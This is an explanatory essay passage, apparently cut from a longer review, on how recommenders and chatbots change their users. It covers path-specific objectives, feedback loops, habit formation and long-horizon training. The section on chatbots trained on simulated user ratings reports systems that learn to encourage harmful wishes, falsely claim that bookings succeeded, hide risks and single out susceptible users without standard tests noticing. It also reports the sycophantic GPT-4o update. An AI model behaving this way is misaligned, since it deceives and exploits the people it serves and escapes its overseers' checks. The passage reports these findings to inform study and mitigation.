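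In an invented example, a news feed can show a reader a quick politics story, a sport story or an in-depth report today. The probability that she returns tomorrow is 90 per cent if she gets the in-depth report and 50 per cent otherwise. If she returns, the feed shows her whatever she is then most likely to open. She would open a politics story 30 per cent of the time, but seeing the sport story today would make her keener on sport, and she would then open another sport story 60 per cent of the time. The default action is the quick politics story, and the discount factor is 0.9.

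| Story today | Click today | Return tomorrow | Click if she returns | Long-term score | Myopic score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick politics story | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.435 | 0.30 | 0.435 |
| Sport story | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.25 | 0.385 |
| In-depth politics report | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.493 | 0.25 | 0.493 |

Each method picks a different story. Long-term training picks the sport story because it counts the clicks the reader makes after becoming keener, which gives a score of 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.520. The path-specific score replaces the 0.60 with the 0.30 that would apply if her preferences had followed the default, which lowers the total to 0.385. The in-depth report's score stays the same because that story gains from her return, not from a change in what she likes.

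In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues imagine an agent with two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through a chosen variable, and the second affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the reward, the agent has an incentive to control that variable. A path-specific objective in effect sets the first copy to the default action and lets the agent choose only the second.

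Whether a path-specific objective "removes" the incentive depends on what the word means, since a reader who is keener on sport would still click more in real life. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reserves "removing" for measures such as restricting the impact a system can have. It uses "hiding" for training with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which the system's outputs have no effect on some part of the user. In these terms, a path-specific objective hides the incentive, as myopic training does.

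### Three sources for the missing preferences

Nobody observes the preferences a user would have had under the default, so designers have to supply them. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways:

- **A default policy.** The designers simulate how the user's preferences would develop under a policy they trust, such as random recommendations. This is the most principled option, but it requires a simulation of the whole system. It uses much the same forecast as the natural shifts of Carroll and colleagues.
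- **An assumed rule of change.** The designers write down how preferences tend to move from one step to the next. This works if they know how people's tastes develop.
- **A fixed state.** The designers hold preferences at a recorded value. This works if they can measure that value and don't expect it to change much.

Whichever preferences the designers supply must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored. If the designers estimated them by tracking the recommender's actual effects on the user, the method would become ordinary long-term training.

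### The ice cream and the person in the way

A small example shows how the objective changes behaviour. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The ice cream will melt if the agent takes the long way, and a person is blocking the short way, which runs beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
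|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Push the person | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total of 10. Here the designers could prevent this by writing a penalty of 11 for pushing. That plan would then be worth −1, and the agent would go the long way for 1. The example is deliberately simple and represents cases in which nobody knows how to write the penalty.

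The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as though the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. The short way then scores 0, even after a push, and the long way scores 1. The agent therefore takes the long way and earns 1, which is also the best possible result under the penalised reward, although the agent was never given that reward.

With this kind of fixed state, the designers hold the person's position at its value when the agent decides. If the person has already fallen in by accident, that value is "in the river", so the short way scores 10 and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues checked this with an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. It occasionally pushed the person by mistake and then took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for pushing, which implies that a push occurred in about 5 per cent of runs.

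They think this flexibility is often desirable. In a recommender, it lets the feed follow a reader's new interests, for example when she takes up politics because her sister is running for the council. But the feed will also follow interests it created itself. Each day it takes her current preferences as given, including any changes caused by yesterday's slates, so unplanned changes can add up.

The objective also gives the agent no reason to avoid harm. The payoffs in the table don't penalize delay, so pushing the person and then going the long way would score 1, the same as without the push. According to a theorem in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from its decision to its reward. By that standard, a path-specific agent might still push the person into the river, but it would not do so intentionally.

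### Frozen preference models

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a simpler version for recommenders. Engineers would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's original tastes. This is a path-specific objective with a fixed state, except that it holds preferences at their original values rather than their current ones.

A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a blog post by Armstrong and Gorman (2021), illustrates the effect. A site suggests five posts, one after another, and the user leaves as soon as she declines one. She has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on each cat post and a 40 per cent chance of clicking on the first panda post, but once she has read one panda post she clicks on every later one. Five panda posts therefore bring 2.0 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring 0.97. A frozen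 model would keep her chance of clicking on pandas at 40 per cent throughout, which gives 0.66 clicks, so the recommender would show her cats.

Building a model of a user's original preferences is hard. Everitt and colleagues stress that it must predict what the original user would click on, without the effect of posts she has read since. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered that post on its own. In an earlier paper on the same design, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggested either assuming that posts don't affect one another or learning from users who have each seen only one post. The commenter replies that the assumption is false in practice and that one post per user leaves very little data. Real recommenders fill such gaps by grouping similar users, which makes it hard to tell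 original opinions from influenced ones.

Freezing also risks lock-in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the model occasionally may not help, because a user whose preferences the system has entrenched may express them again. Frequent retraining would also let the model incorporate changes that the recommender caused.

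### The test on a simulated news site

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had used to study selection among recommenders. They kept its ten types of user and ten types of article, and ran 20 recommenders for 2,000 steps with population-based training. They treated users' preferences as delicate but loyalty to the site as robust, because they thought a site may fairly win people's loyalty by serving them well.

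The researchers applied the path-specific objective to the selection step, which had brought long-term incentives back in the earlier experiments. Each recommender still learned to predict clicks, but it was now ranked by how well it would have done with users whose preferences had followed the default. They tried all three kinds of default: the users' starting preferences, the preferences they would have had after random recommendations, and a rule that made each user's favourite topic slightly more attractive at every step.

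Averaged over 100 random seeds, preferences stayed closer to where they started under all three versions than under selection on ordinary accuracy. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was comparable, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping looked better at first but ended with more drift.

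But preferences still moved a good deal for reasons unrelated to incentives. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing people the topics they like, and in this simulation repetition makes people like a topic more. The site is therefore not stable in the sense the method requires. The researchers also couldn't say how much drift would have been best. In the ice-cream example they could check behaviour against a penalty for pushing, but they had no such standard for preferences.

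The test was also easier than real use, because the program stored every user's exact preferences and the rule by which those preferences changed. If a real platform used the method in training but chose between finished versions of its recommender in a live trial, the incentive to change preferences would return, as it does with myopic training.

### Why experiments can't supply the answer

Experiments on real users can replace simulation for measuring path-specific effects within a single step, but they generally can't identify effects beyond one step, however many users take part.

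For example, the in-depth report makes the reader more likely to visit tomorrow. That visit has two effects. It gives her a chance to click, which the objective should count, and it exposes her to more posts that may change her preferences, which the objective should leave out. To measure only the first effect, the platform would need a reader who visited tomorrow but whose preferences developed as though she hadn't, and no trial contains such a reader. Farquhar and colleagues take the general condition from earlier work on causality. The effect can't be identified when the action affects an intermediate variable that then affects the reward both along a path the objective counts and along one it leaves out.

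A programmer can create this impossible reader in a simulation by running it twice and combining the results. The method therefore needs a model of how users choose and change, which is difficult to build from logs. Farquhar and colleagues say that outside simulation, further assumptions may make it possible to approximate the effect, or at least to limit the range of its possible size.

Mistakes in the model matter less here than in a test before release, though. A simulated test that underestimates how much a feed changes people may let a harmful feed pass. With a path-specific objective, a poor estimate of the user's default preferences may lead to recommendations that suit her badly, but the recommender still can't gain by changing her, as long as the estimate doesn't respond to what the recommender does. For example, if a frozen model wrongly predicts that the reader likes gardening,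 her feed will be dull and full of gardening, but the recommender won't be rewarded for giving her that taste.

### When another variable stands in for preferences

That last condition is easy to break by accident. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game in which an AI chooses opponents for new players in order to sell them equipment. The AI can match a beginner with a much better player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, thinks the weapon made the difference and buys one. To discourage this, the designers have the AI predict purchases from the beginner's original ranking of the weapons, not her ranking after the match.

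This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that is equally good but costs more. The match changes only how she ranks the weapons. Using her original ranking, the AI predicts that she will buy the cheaper sword, so it has no incentive to show off the flashy one.

In a variant of the example, the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, and watching a skilled opponent also teaches the beginner how to fight with it. In the AI's data, learning to use a mace and coming to overrate it always happen together, so the data can't show whether players buy maces because they rank them highly or because they know how to use them. If the AI has learned the second explanation, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching beginners with mace-wielders.

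The same mistake could occur with a recommender. Suppose designers treat opinions as delicate but the list of accounts a person follows as robust, although X's algorithm changed both. The list contains much of the same information as the opinions, and a model could use it to predict clicks. The recommender would then have an incentive to change whom people follow, and their opinions might change too.

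One of the researchers behind the original diagrams agreed, in a reply to the post, that a system could influence opinions as a side effect even without an incentive to control them. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman's side answered that the danger goes beyond a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

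The designers could add the player's knowledge to the list of delicate states, along with anything else that turned out to be a proxy for her ranking. But the commenter with the panda example points out that each addition leaves the AI less able to increase sales, and that it would eventually be simpler to choose opponents at random. Similarly, treating more of a feed user's state as delicate gives more protection but discards more of the later rewards that distinguish this method from myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and causal diagrams don't settle it.

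### Extensions to other people and other harms

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) extends the idea from preferences to deception. It uses path-specific objectives to train agents that don't gain by deceiving others, and compares this approach with shielding in two simple games. A shield monitors an agent's policy and substitutes a safe one when it finds a violation. Shielding could suit recommenders because it checks what a system does whatever its incentives are, but somebody would have to define what counts as a violation.

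People who write posts also adapt to whatever the algorithm promotes, and they may have their own reasons to change readers' opinions. Most of the analysis above treats the behaviour of everyone except the recommender and the reader as fixed. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) provides a general way to evaluate and modify incentives among several agents. A platform would need a tool like this to account for post authors and advertisers. As far as published work shows, nobody has yet trained a deployed recommender with a path-specific objective.

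### Changing someone without an incentive to change her

Carroll and colleagues group the 2022 method with the natural standard because it judges actions by the preferences people would have had anyway. The method therefore has the same flaw, and an assistant trained this way would still push Derek into becoming a poet. As a poet, he would rate each step of his life at −10, but the score would never include those ratings.

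The two groups disagree partly about what an incentive is. For Farquhar and colleagues, a system has an incentive to control preferences only if it can gain reward through them. The assistant gains reward through Derek's poems instead, so it has no such incentive. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every policy that is best under it changes how the person develops. By this broader definition, the assistant does have an incentive. The narrower definition fits the worry that a recommender will use people's preferences as a means to clicks, but the broader one fits the concern of someone like Derek, who is made miserable whether or not the system gains reward through his preferences.

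*Constructive Alignment* goes further and treats the way people's preferences develop as something designers should actively govern. This could in principle protect Derek, since designers would consider where his preferences were heading. But they would also have to say which preferences he ought to end up with, which is the task that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

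## Influence that remains when rewards are short-term

Myopic training and path-specific objectives both remove the reward for changing people, but recommendations can still change them. A myopic feed shows a reader what she already likes most, and if seeing it makes her like it more, a small preference can grow into a large one.

### How a small preference grows

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe this loop with a simple model. A user's interest in an item is a number μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. In the simplest version, each time the feed shows her the item, her interest changes by the rule

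new μ = (1 + k) × old μ + b

where k and b depend on the person and the item. If k is positive and b is zero, seeing the item strengthens whatever she already feels about it. Her interest in items that the feed doesn't show stays the same.

This short run uses invented figures, with k set to 0.1 and b to 0. The reader's interest starts at 0.5 for sport and 0.4 for politics, and the feed always shows whichever she currently likes more. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), the formula Jiang and colleagues use in their simulations.

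| Sport stories shown | Interest in sport | Chance of clicking on sport | Interest in politics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 69% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 79% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 3.36 | 97% | 0.40 | 2.96 |

The feed responds only to her present interests, yet it turns a slight preference into one that makes her almost certain to click. If politics had started at 0.6, she would have become a politics enthusiast instead.

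The result depends on how she reacts to repetition. If k were −0.1, her interest in sport would fall to 0.36 after three stories, and the feed would switch to politics.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Their main result allows for random ups and downs. Interests degenerate *weakly* if they exceed every limit at some point but may come back. This happens if there is a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Interests degenerate *strongly*, moving away for good, if it is also true that single changes are limited in size and that very strong likes and dislikes keep growing on average by at least a fixed amount.

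Weak degeneracy is easy to meet because, given unlimited time, chance will push even an interest that usually returns to the middle to an extreme. Strong degeneracy is more worrying, and neither condition for it involves the recommender's reward. If an item meets those conditions, a platform can prevent runaway interest only by limiting how many times it shows the item. Without such a limit, its choice of recommender affects only how fast interest runs away.

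### Which recommenders change users fastest

To compare speeds, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click changes her interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. (The paper says that interest in every item runs away. But the amount is negative for about half the items, so a click on one of them lowers interest, and on average her interest returns to the middle.)

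The user's interests changed fastest by far under a recommender that was given each item's effect on her interests and always picked the items with the largest positive effect. This recommender also got the most clicks in the long run. A greedy recommender, which was given her exact current interests and showed her the top five items, changed them second fastest. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn her interests from clicks, were slower. Random recommendations were slowest but still caused some drift, as on the simulated news site. Under every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

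More accurate predictions can therefore make the problem worse. A little random noise made the greedy recommender change the user even faster, because it led the recommender to items that she came to like more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the change. Adding new items at a steady rate stopped the runaway growth under both bandit algorithms and the random recommender, but not under the greedy recommender.

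### Drift and sameness in newer simulations

Opinions can follow the same loop as tastes. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, a 2025 simulation study, varied how closely the recommender matched content to users' opinions. Closer matching raised engagement. With the closest matching, a population that started less polarised watched about as much as one that started polarised, which suggests the recommender had made the first population more like the second.

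*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, recommending more content that differed from users' opinions reduced both polarisation and engagement. A platform that judges its feed by engagement therefore has a reason not to do this. Users can also reduce a platform's influence themselves. In the model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who gradually cuts down her use of the platform drifts back to her original opinion, but she eventually stops using it altogether.

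Recommenders can also make people's purchases more alike. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of shopping based on the records of 2,191 Amazon customers. The recommenders learned from past purchases and retrained every month, with no reward for changing customers. Always following recommendations, rather than never following them, increased the overlap between different customers' purchases by 110 per cent with a recommender called LightGCN, but reduced it by 33 per cent with another, NeuMF. Knowing that a recommender was trained on immediate choices is therefore not enough to predict its effect on users.

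The 2025 paper also reported that recommendations broadened what each person bought. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) qualify this finding in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, which tested eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and music listening. People who followed more recommendations ended with more varied habits than people who followed fewer, especially in the music data, but each person's habits narrowed over time.

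The recommenders can't be the only cause, because the narrowing happened at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero. The simulation's rule for independent choices probably contributes, since it draws 40 per cent of the options from a person's past favourites and 40 per cent from current bestsellers. The concentration of sales on a few products is easier to attribute to recommendations. On a scale from 0 (all products sell equally) to 1 (one product gets all the sales), it was 0.71 when Amazon customers ignored a recommender called SpectralCF and 0.95 when they always followed it.

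### When use becomes a habit

A feed can also change what someone does without changing what she values. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model a user's decisions as a mixture of planning and habit:

value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habit value

The planned value reflects the consequences the user foresees, while the habit value reflects how rewarding the action has been in the past. The number β sets how much weight the planned value gets.

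Suppose a woman is deciding whether to open an app or go for a walk, and that β, the weight on her planned values, is 0.4 (all figures here are invented). Thinking ahead, she values the app at −0.5 and the walk at 0.4. With no habit for either, the app scores −0.20 and the walk 0.16, so she walks. After months of enjoyable moments on the app, its habit value has risen to 1. The app now scores 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.40, so she opens it, even though her planned values haven't changed. A test that infers preferences from clicks would record a stronger preference for the app.

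In the simulation, the recommender was a bandit algorithm that gained a point when the user accepted a recommendation and lost one when she rejected it. Its reward did not include later use. Even so, among users for whom the researchers had made most content addictive, most ended up choosing short-term rewards too often. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform.

Livella and colleagues then added a second module that gained a point when the user avoided content and lost one when she used the app for too long. This reduced addictive behaviour, but many users eventually stopped using the platform. Letting both modules learn from every interaction made moderate use more stable. The simulation shows that addictive habits can form even when the recommender doesn't plan ahead. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers chose which content was addictive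 and the paper gives no figures for these results. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025), which uses a similar model, attributes overuse of social media to people's difficulty in weighing immediate rewards against long-term benefits.

### The company as an outer loop

A company can select for recommenders that build habits, even if each version is myopic. If its staff release whichever version brings users back most often in trials, a version that happens to build stronger habits is more likely to be released. The staff's choice plays the same role as the selection step in population-based training.

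A rough calculation shows how small differences could add up. Suppose a company compares 20 versions that differ by chance in how much they increase return visits by forming habits. The standard deviation of this effect is 0.1 per cent, and random error in the trial is just as large. The winner will then be about 0.13 per cent above the average version. If each new set of versions starts from the last winner, ten rounds would raise return visits by about 1.3 per cent through stronger habits, although nobody set out to create them.

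Unlike population-based training, staff can ask why a version won and reject it if they dislike the reason. But they can't tell from a figure for return visits whether the version influenced users or served them better, because either can bring people back.

Companies select versions by later results. For example, the automated system at YouTube judges changes by long-term metrics, though the ranking model it improves isn't limited to short-term rewards. Such accounts don't establish that a version won *because* it had changed its users. That would require a trial that separates the effect of changes in users from the effect of better recommendations, as Google's advertising experiments did.

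### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

Experiments with language models test more directly what training on immediate reactions can do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user might. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

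| Setting | Turns rated | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | To encourage harmful wishes, such as taking drugs or stealing |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had worked, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice about a risky action | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the action |

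The therapy and political settings were fully myopic, because training counted only the rating of a single reply. In the other two, the score averaged the ratings from both turns, so the second rating also counted partly towards the first reply. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

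At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. For the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice, and only 2 per cent reward the chatbot for encouraging their harmful wishes. The chatbot's notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The chatbot could also distinguish susceptible users without such an obvious clue. When the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to use the colour. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to tell users apart by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. In both experiments, half of the users were susceptible.

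The experiment shows that training can teach a system to exploit people's weaknesses even when it isn't rewarded for anything that happens after the conversation. It doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's lasting preferences, because the users were simulated only during the conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes in people. They also concede that some settings are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and taking the risky action always led to a good experience. They claim only that such behaviour can emerge if some users give this kind of feedback.

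### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

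The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't report a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

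Results from the automated evaluations before release had looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users also seemed to like the new model, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

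This episode is clear evidence of a company acting as an outer loop. Users' approval was part of the reward during training and then a factor in deciding whether to release the model, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to seek approval. The evidence on retention is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't say whether "usage patterns" included how often people came back. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which would let human judgement interrupt the loop.

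### Is unplanned influence weaker and easier to detect?

A defender of myopic training could accept all of this and still argue that influence is at least weaker and easier to detect when nobody planned it and the system isn't rewarded for it.

Simulations support the claim that recommenders influence users less when rewards are short-term. In the work of Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained on short-term rewards moved users about half as far from their initial preferences as those trained on long-term rewards. In a 2019 paper by Jiang and colleagues, a greedy recommender changed its user more slowly than a planner that picked items for their effect on her. The difference may not be large enough to protect people who use a feed for years. The long-run formula in the 2019 paper suggests that if the greedy recommender settled on five items with typical positive effects, it would change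 the user about 60 per cent as fast as the planner, taking five months to produce the change the planner produced in three.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. But the longer training was unstable, so this result can't show whether better long-term training would have been more harmful.

The claim about detection is harder to defend. Planned influence can leave a trace in the recommendations, such as the seldom-clicked posts in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. A myopic feed shows people what they are likely to click on now, so no single set of recommendations looks suspicious. Retraining a system without later rewards could expose planning, but it would change nothing in a myopic system, which was already trained without them. A before-and-after comparison with another feed could still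 detect a change in users, whatever caused it.

The GPT-4o case partly supports the defender, because OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of completing the release. But anyone could see the flattery in a single reply, while a feed that slowly narrows someone's interests produces nothing so obvious. Harmful behaviour was also hard to detect in the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. Their scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, they were no different from the original model's. When the researchers had a chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

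Filtering the training data with another language model reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of booking instead, which the filter often missed.

Averages hide this kind of targeting. If a feed shifts 2 per cent of its users by half a standard deviation and leaves everyone else unchanged, the average shift is 0.01 standard deviations. A trial would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A trial of susceptible people alone would need about 63 in each group, but the platform would have to know who they were. The experiment with favourite colours suggests that a system may learn to recognise them by a sign that no tester would think to check.

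## What short-term rewards give up, and whether human foresight can replace it

People often complain that recommenders are already too short-sighted, because they are optimized for the next click when users would rather have a feed they are still glad of next month. If this is right, training them on short-term rewards could make feeds worse for users even as it removes the incentive to manipulate them.

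### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform can fail its users even if its operators want only to make them happy. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl, though she may have hoped someone would take it away.

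In their model, a user watching a stream of videos has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and knows roughly how much she wants to watch. The impulsive self responds only to the latest video. If that video appeals to it, she watches the next one, and the reflective self gets no chance to stop.

The model uses four numbers. While the reflective self is still interested, each video is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each video she remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self keeps her watching with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness". On average,

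videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the videos she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. She doesn't open the app if the value of a visit would be negative.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9 (invented figures), she wants to watch ten videos. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses videos with more pull on her impulsive self.

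| Pull of the videos (p) | Videos she wants | Videos she watches | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform can see how many videos she watches but not what they are worth to her. Raising p from 0 to 0.9 nearly doubles her viewing but removes 90 per cent of its value to her. At a p of about 0.91, she watches 20 videos, the longest session she will accept, and the visit is worth nothing to her. If p rises slightly further, she abruptly quits, and the platform would struggle to explain why because her viewing had been rising until then.

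More pull can be good for her, because more gripping videos may also be better. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. She then does best when p is about 0.68, where she watches 12 videos and gets a value of 14.7. A platform that maximises viewing would raise p to about 0.95, where she watches nearly 30 videos and again gets no value from them.

### A short-sighted user is not a short-sighted training rule

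Myopic training concerns which rewards the training counts, not the user's impulsive self, and either can occur without the other. For example, a recommender trained to maximise the length of a whole session has a fairly long horizon, yet in the table it would choose the videos that most exploit her impulsiveness.

A myopic recommender might do better or worse, depending on the app's design. When videos play automatically one after another, a video's pull affects whether the user watches the next one, so a reward for her reaction to the current video does not reward pull. But Kleinberg and colleagues also model an app that offers several thumbnails, where the user immediately picks any that appeals to her impulsive self. A myopic reward for clicks would directly favour such thumbnails.

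The user's preferences stay the same throughout the model, so a simulated test for preference shifts would not flag a feed that kept her watching twice as long as she wanted.

The model also supports looking beyond a single session. Since the reflective self decides whether to open the app, a change that lengthens sessions while fewer people come back has probably made the videos more gripping and less worthwhile. This is the best theoretical argument for training on retention, the share of users who return. The argument is weaker if people return out of habit, as in the simulation by Livella and colleagues, or because a notification prompts them to open the app before they have thought about whether they want to.

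Surveys can supply information that viewing figures lack. If users say they meant to watch 10 videos and the logs show 19, the gap of 9 implies a p of 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this gap, because a platform that nobody visits also causes no regret. They suggest using the small amount of survey data to identify the kinds of content for which engagement is a good guide.

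### Google's three-month advertising studies

The clearest evidence that a longer view can benefit users comes from Google's studies of how people's reactions to search adverts change. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe these studies in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Each study usually lasted about three months and measured "ads blindness", a growing tendency to ignore adverts, and its opposite, "sightedness".

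To follow these changes as they happened, Google compared two groups seeing the same new adverts. One group saw them every day. Google picked a new second group each day from people who normally saw the old adverts. Any difference in clicks between the groups on a given day therefore came from what they had seen before. People's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

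*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) attributes the change to the quality of the adverts that people had already seen or clicked on, measured by how relevant each advert was and how good a page it led to. In 2011, Google changed the ranking in its advertising auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each advert. Google also halved mobile advertising over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figure.

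A short horizon would have led to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that extra adverts raise clicks by 5 per cent today but eventually make people 10 per cent less willing to click. Clicks end up at 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 of their original level, but a short trial would measure only the initial 5 per cent rise.

Most users would consider fewer and better adverts an improvement, so this is evidence of better service as well as of more clicks. It also complicates the case for removing every reward for changing people. Google had a reason to show fewer adverts because it counted how adverts changed its users. Myopic training would have removed that reason, as would a path-specific objective if its designers had treated willingness to click as a delicate state.

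### Recommenders trained to look further ahead

Live tests of recommenders have also found gains from longer horizons, but it is harder to tell whether users benefited. *RecoMind* (2025) made the most direct comparison, testing reinforcement learning over a session against a greedy policy that looked one step ahead, on a video platform with 40 million users. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that assigns value to the long-run relationship between a viewer and each creator. At Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trained recommendations on whether people later returned to images they had saved, and tested them for two months with about 12 million users in each group.

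| Platform | How far training looked ahead | Measured gain | Better service or more use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed video platform | The rest of the session | Videos watched up 8.85%, videos saved up 3.69% | Mostly more use, though saving a video suggests some value |
| Kuaishou | The whole relationship between viewer and creator | Watch time up 0.131%, time in the app up 0.083%, weekly retention up 0.021% | More use |
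| Pinterest | Return to a saved image the same day or within seven days | Clicks on revisited images up 0.95% to 1.42% | Some sign of usefulness, since people returned to things they had chosen to keep |

The Kuaishou paper calls even a 0.02 per cent gain in retention highly significant and says it reflects millions of additional active users. That user count seems too high. *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on Kuaishou's search engine, reports that the app has more than 400 million daily users, and 0.021 per cent of 400 million is 84,000. The app would need nearly 5 billion users for the gain to reach one million.

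YouTube's ranking model also takes future rewards into account. YouTube's automated engineering system found a small gain by making one change to the reward, so that gain doesn't show how much the longer horizon contributes.

The newest work continues in the same direction. *SaFRO* used a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day, which is a short horizon for measuring retention. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports seven-day trials on a short-video platform in which long-term retention, watch time, likes and comments all rose, and describes all of these as measures of "user satisfaction". By that standard, the viewer in the table above becomes more satisfied as her session grows from 10 videos to 19. None of these results include users' own views on whether the extra time was worth it.

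### What a platform would lose

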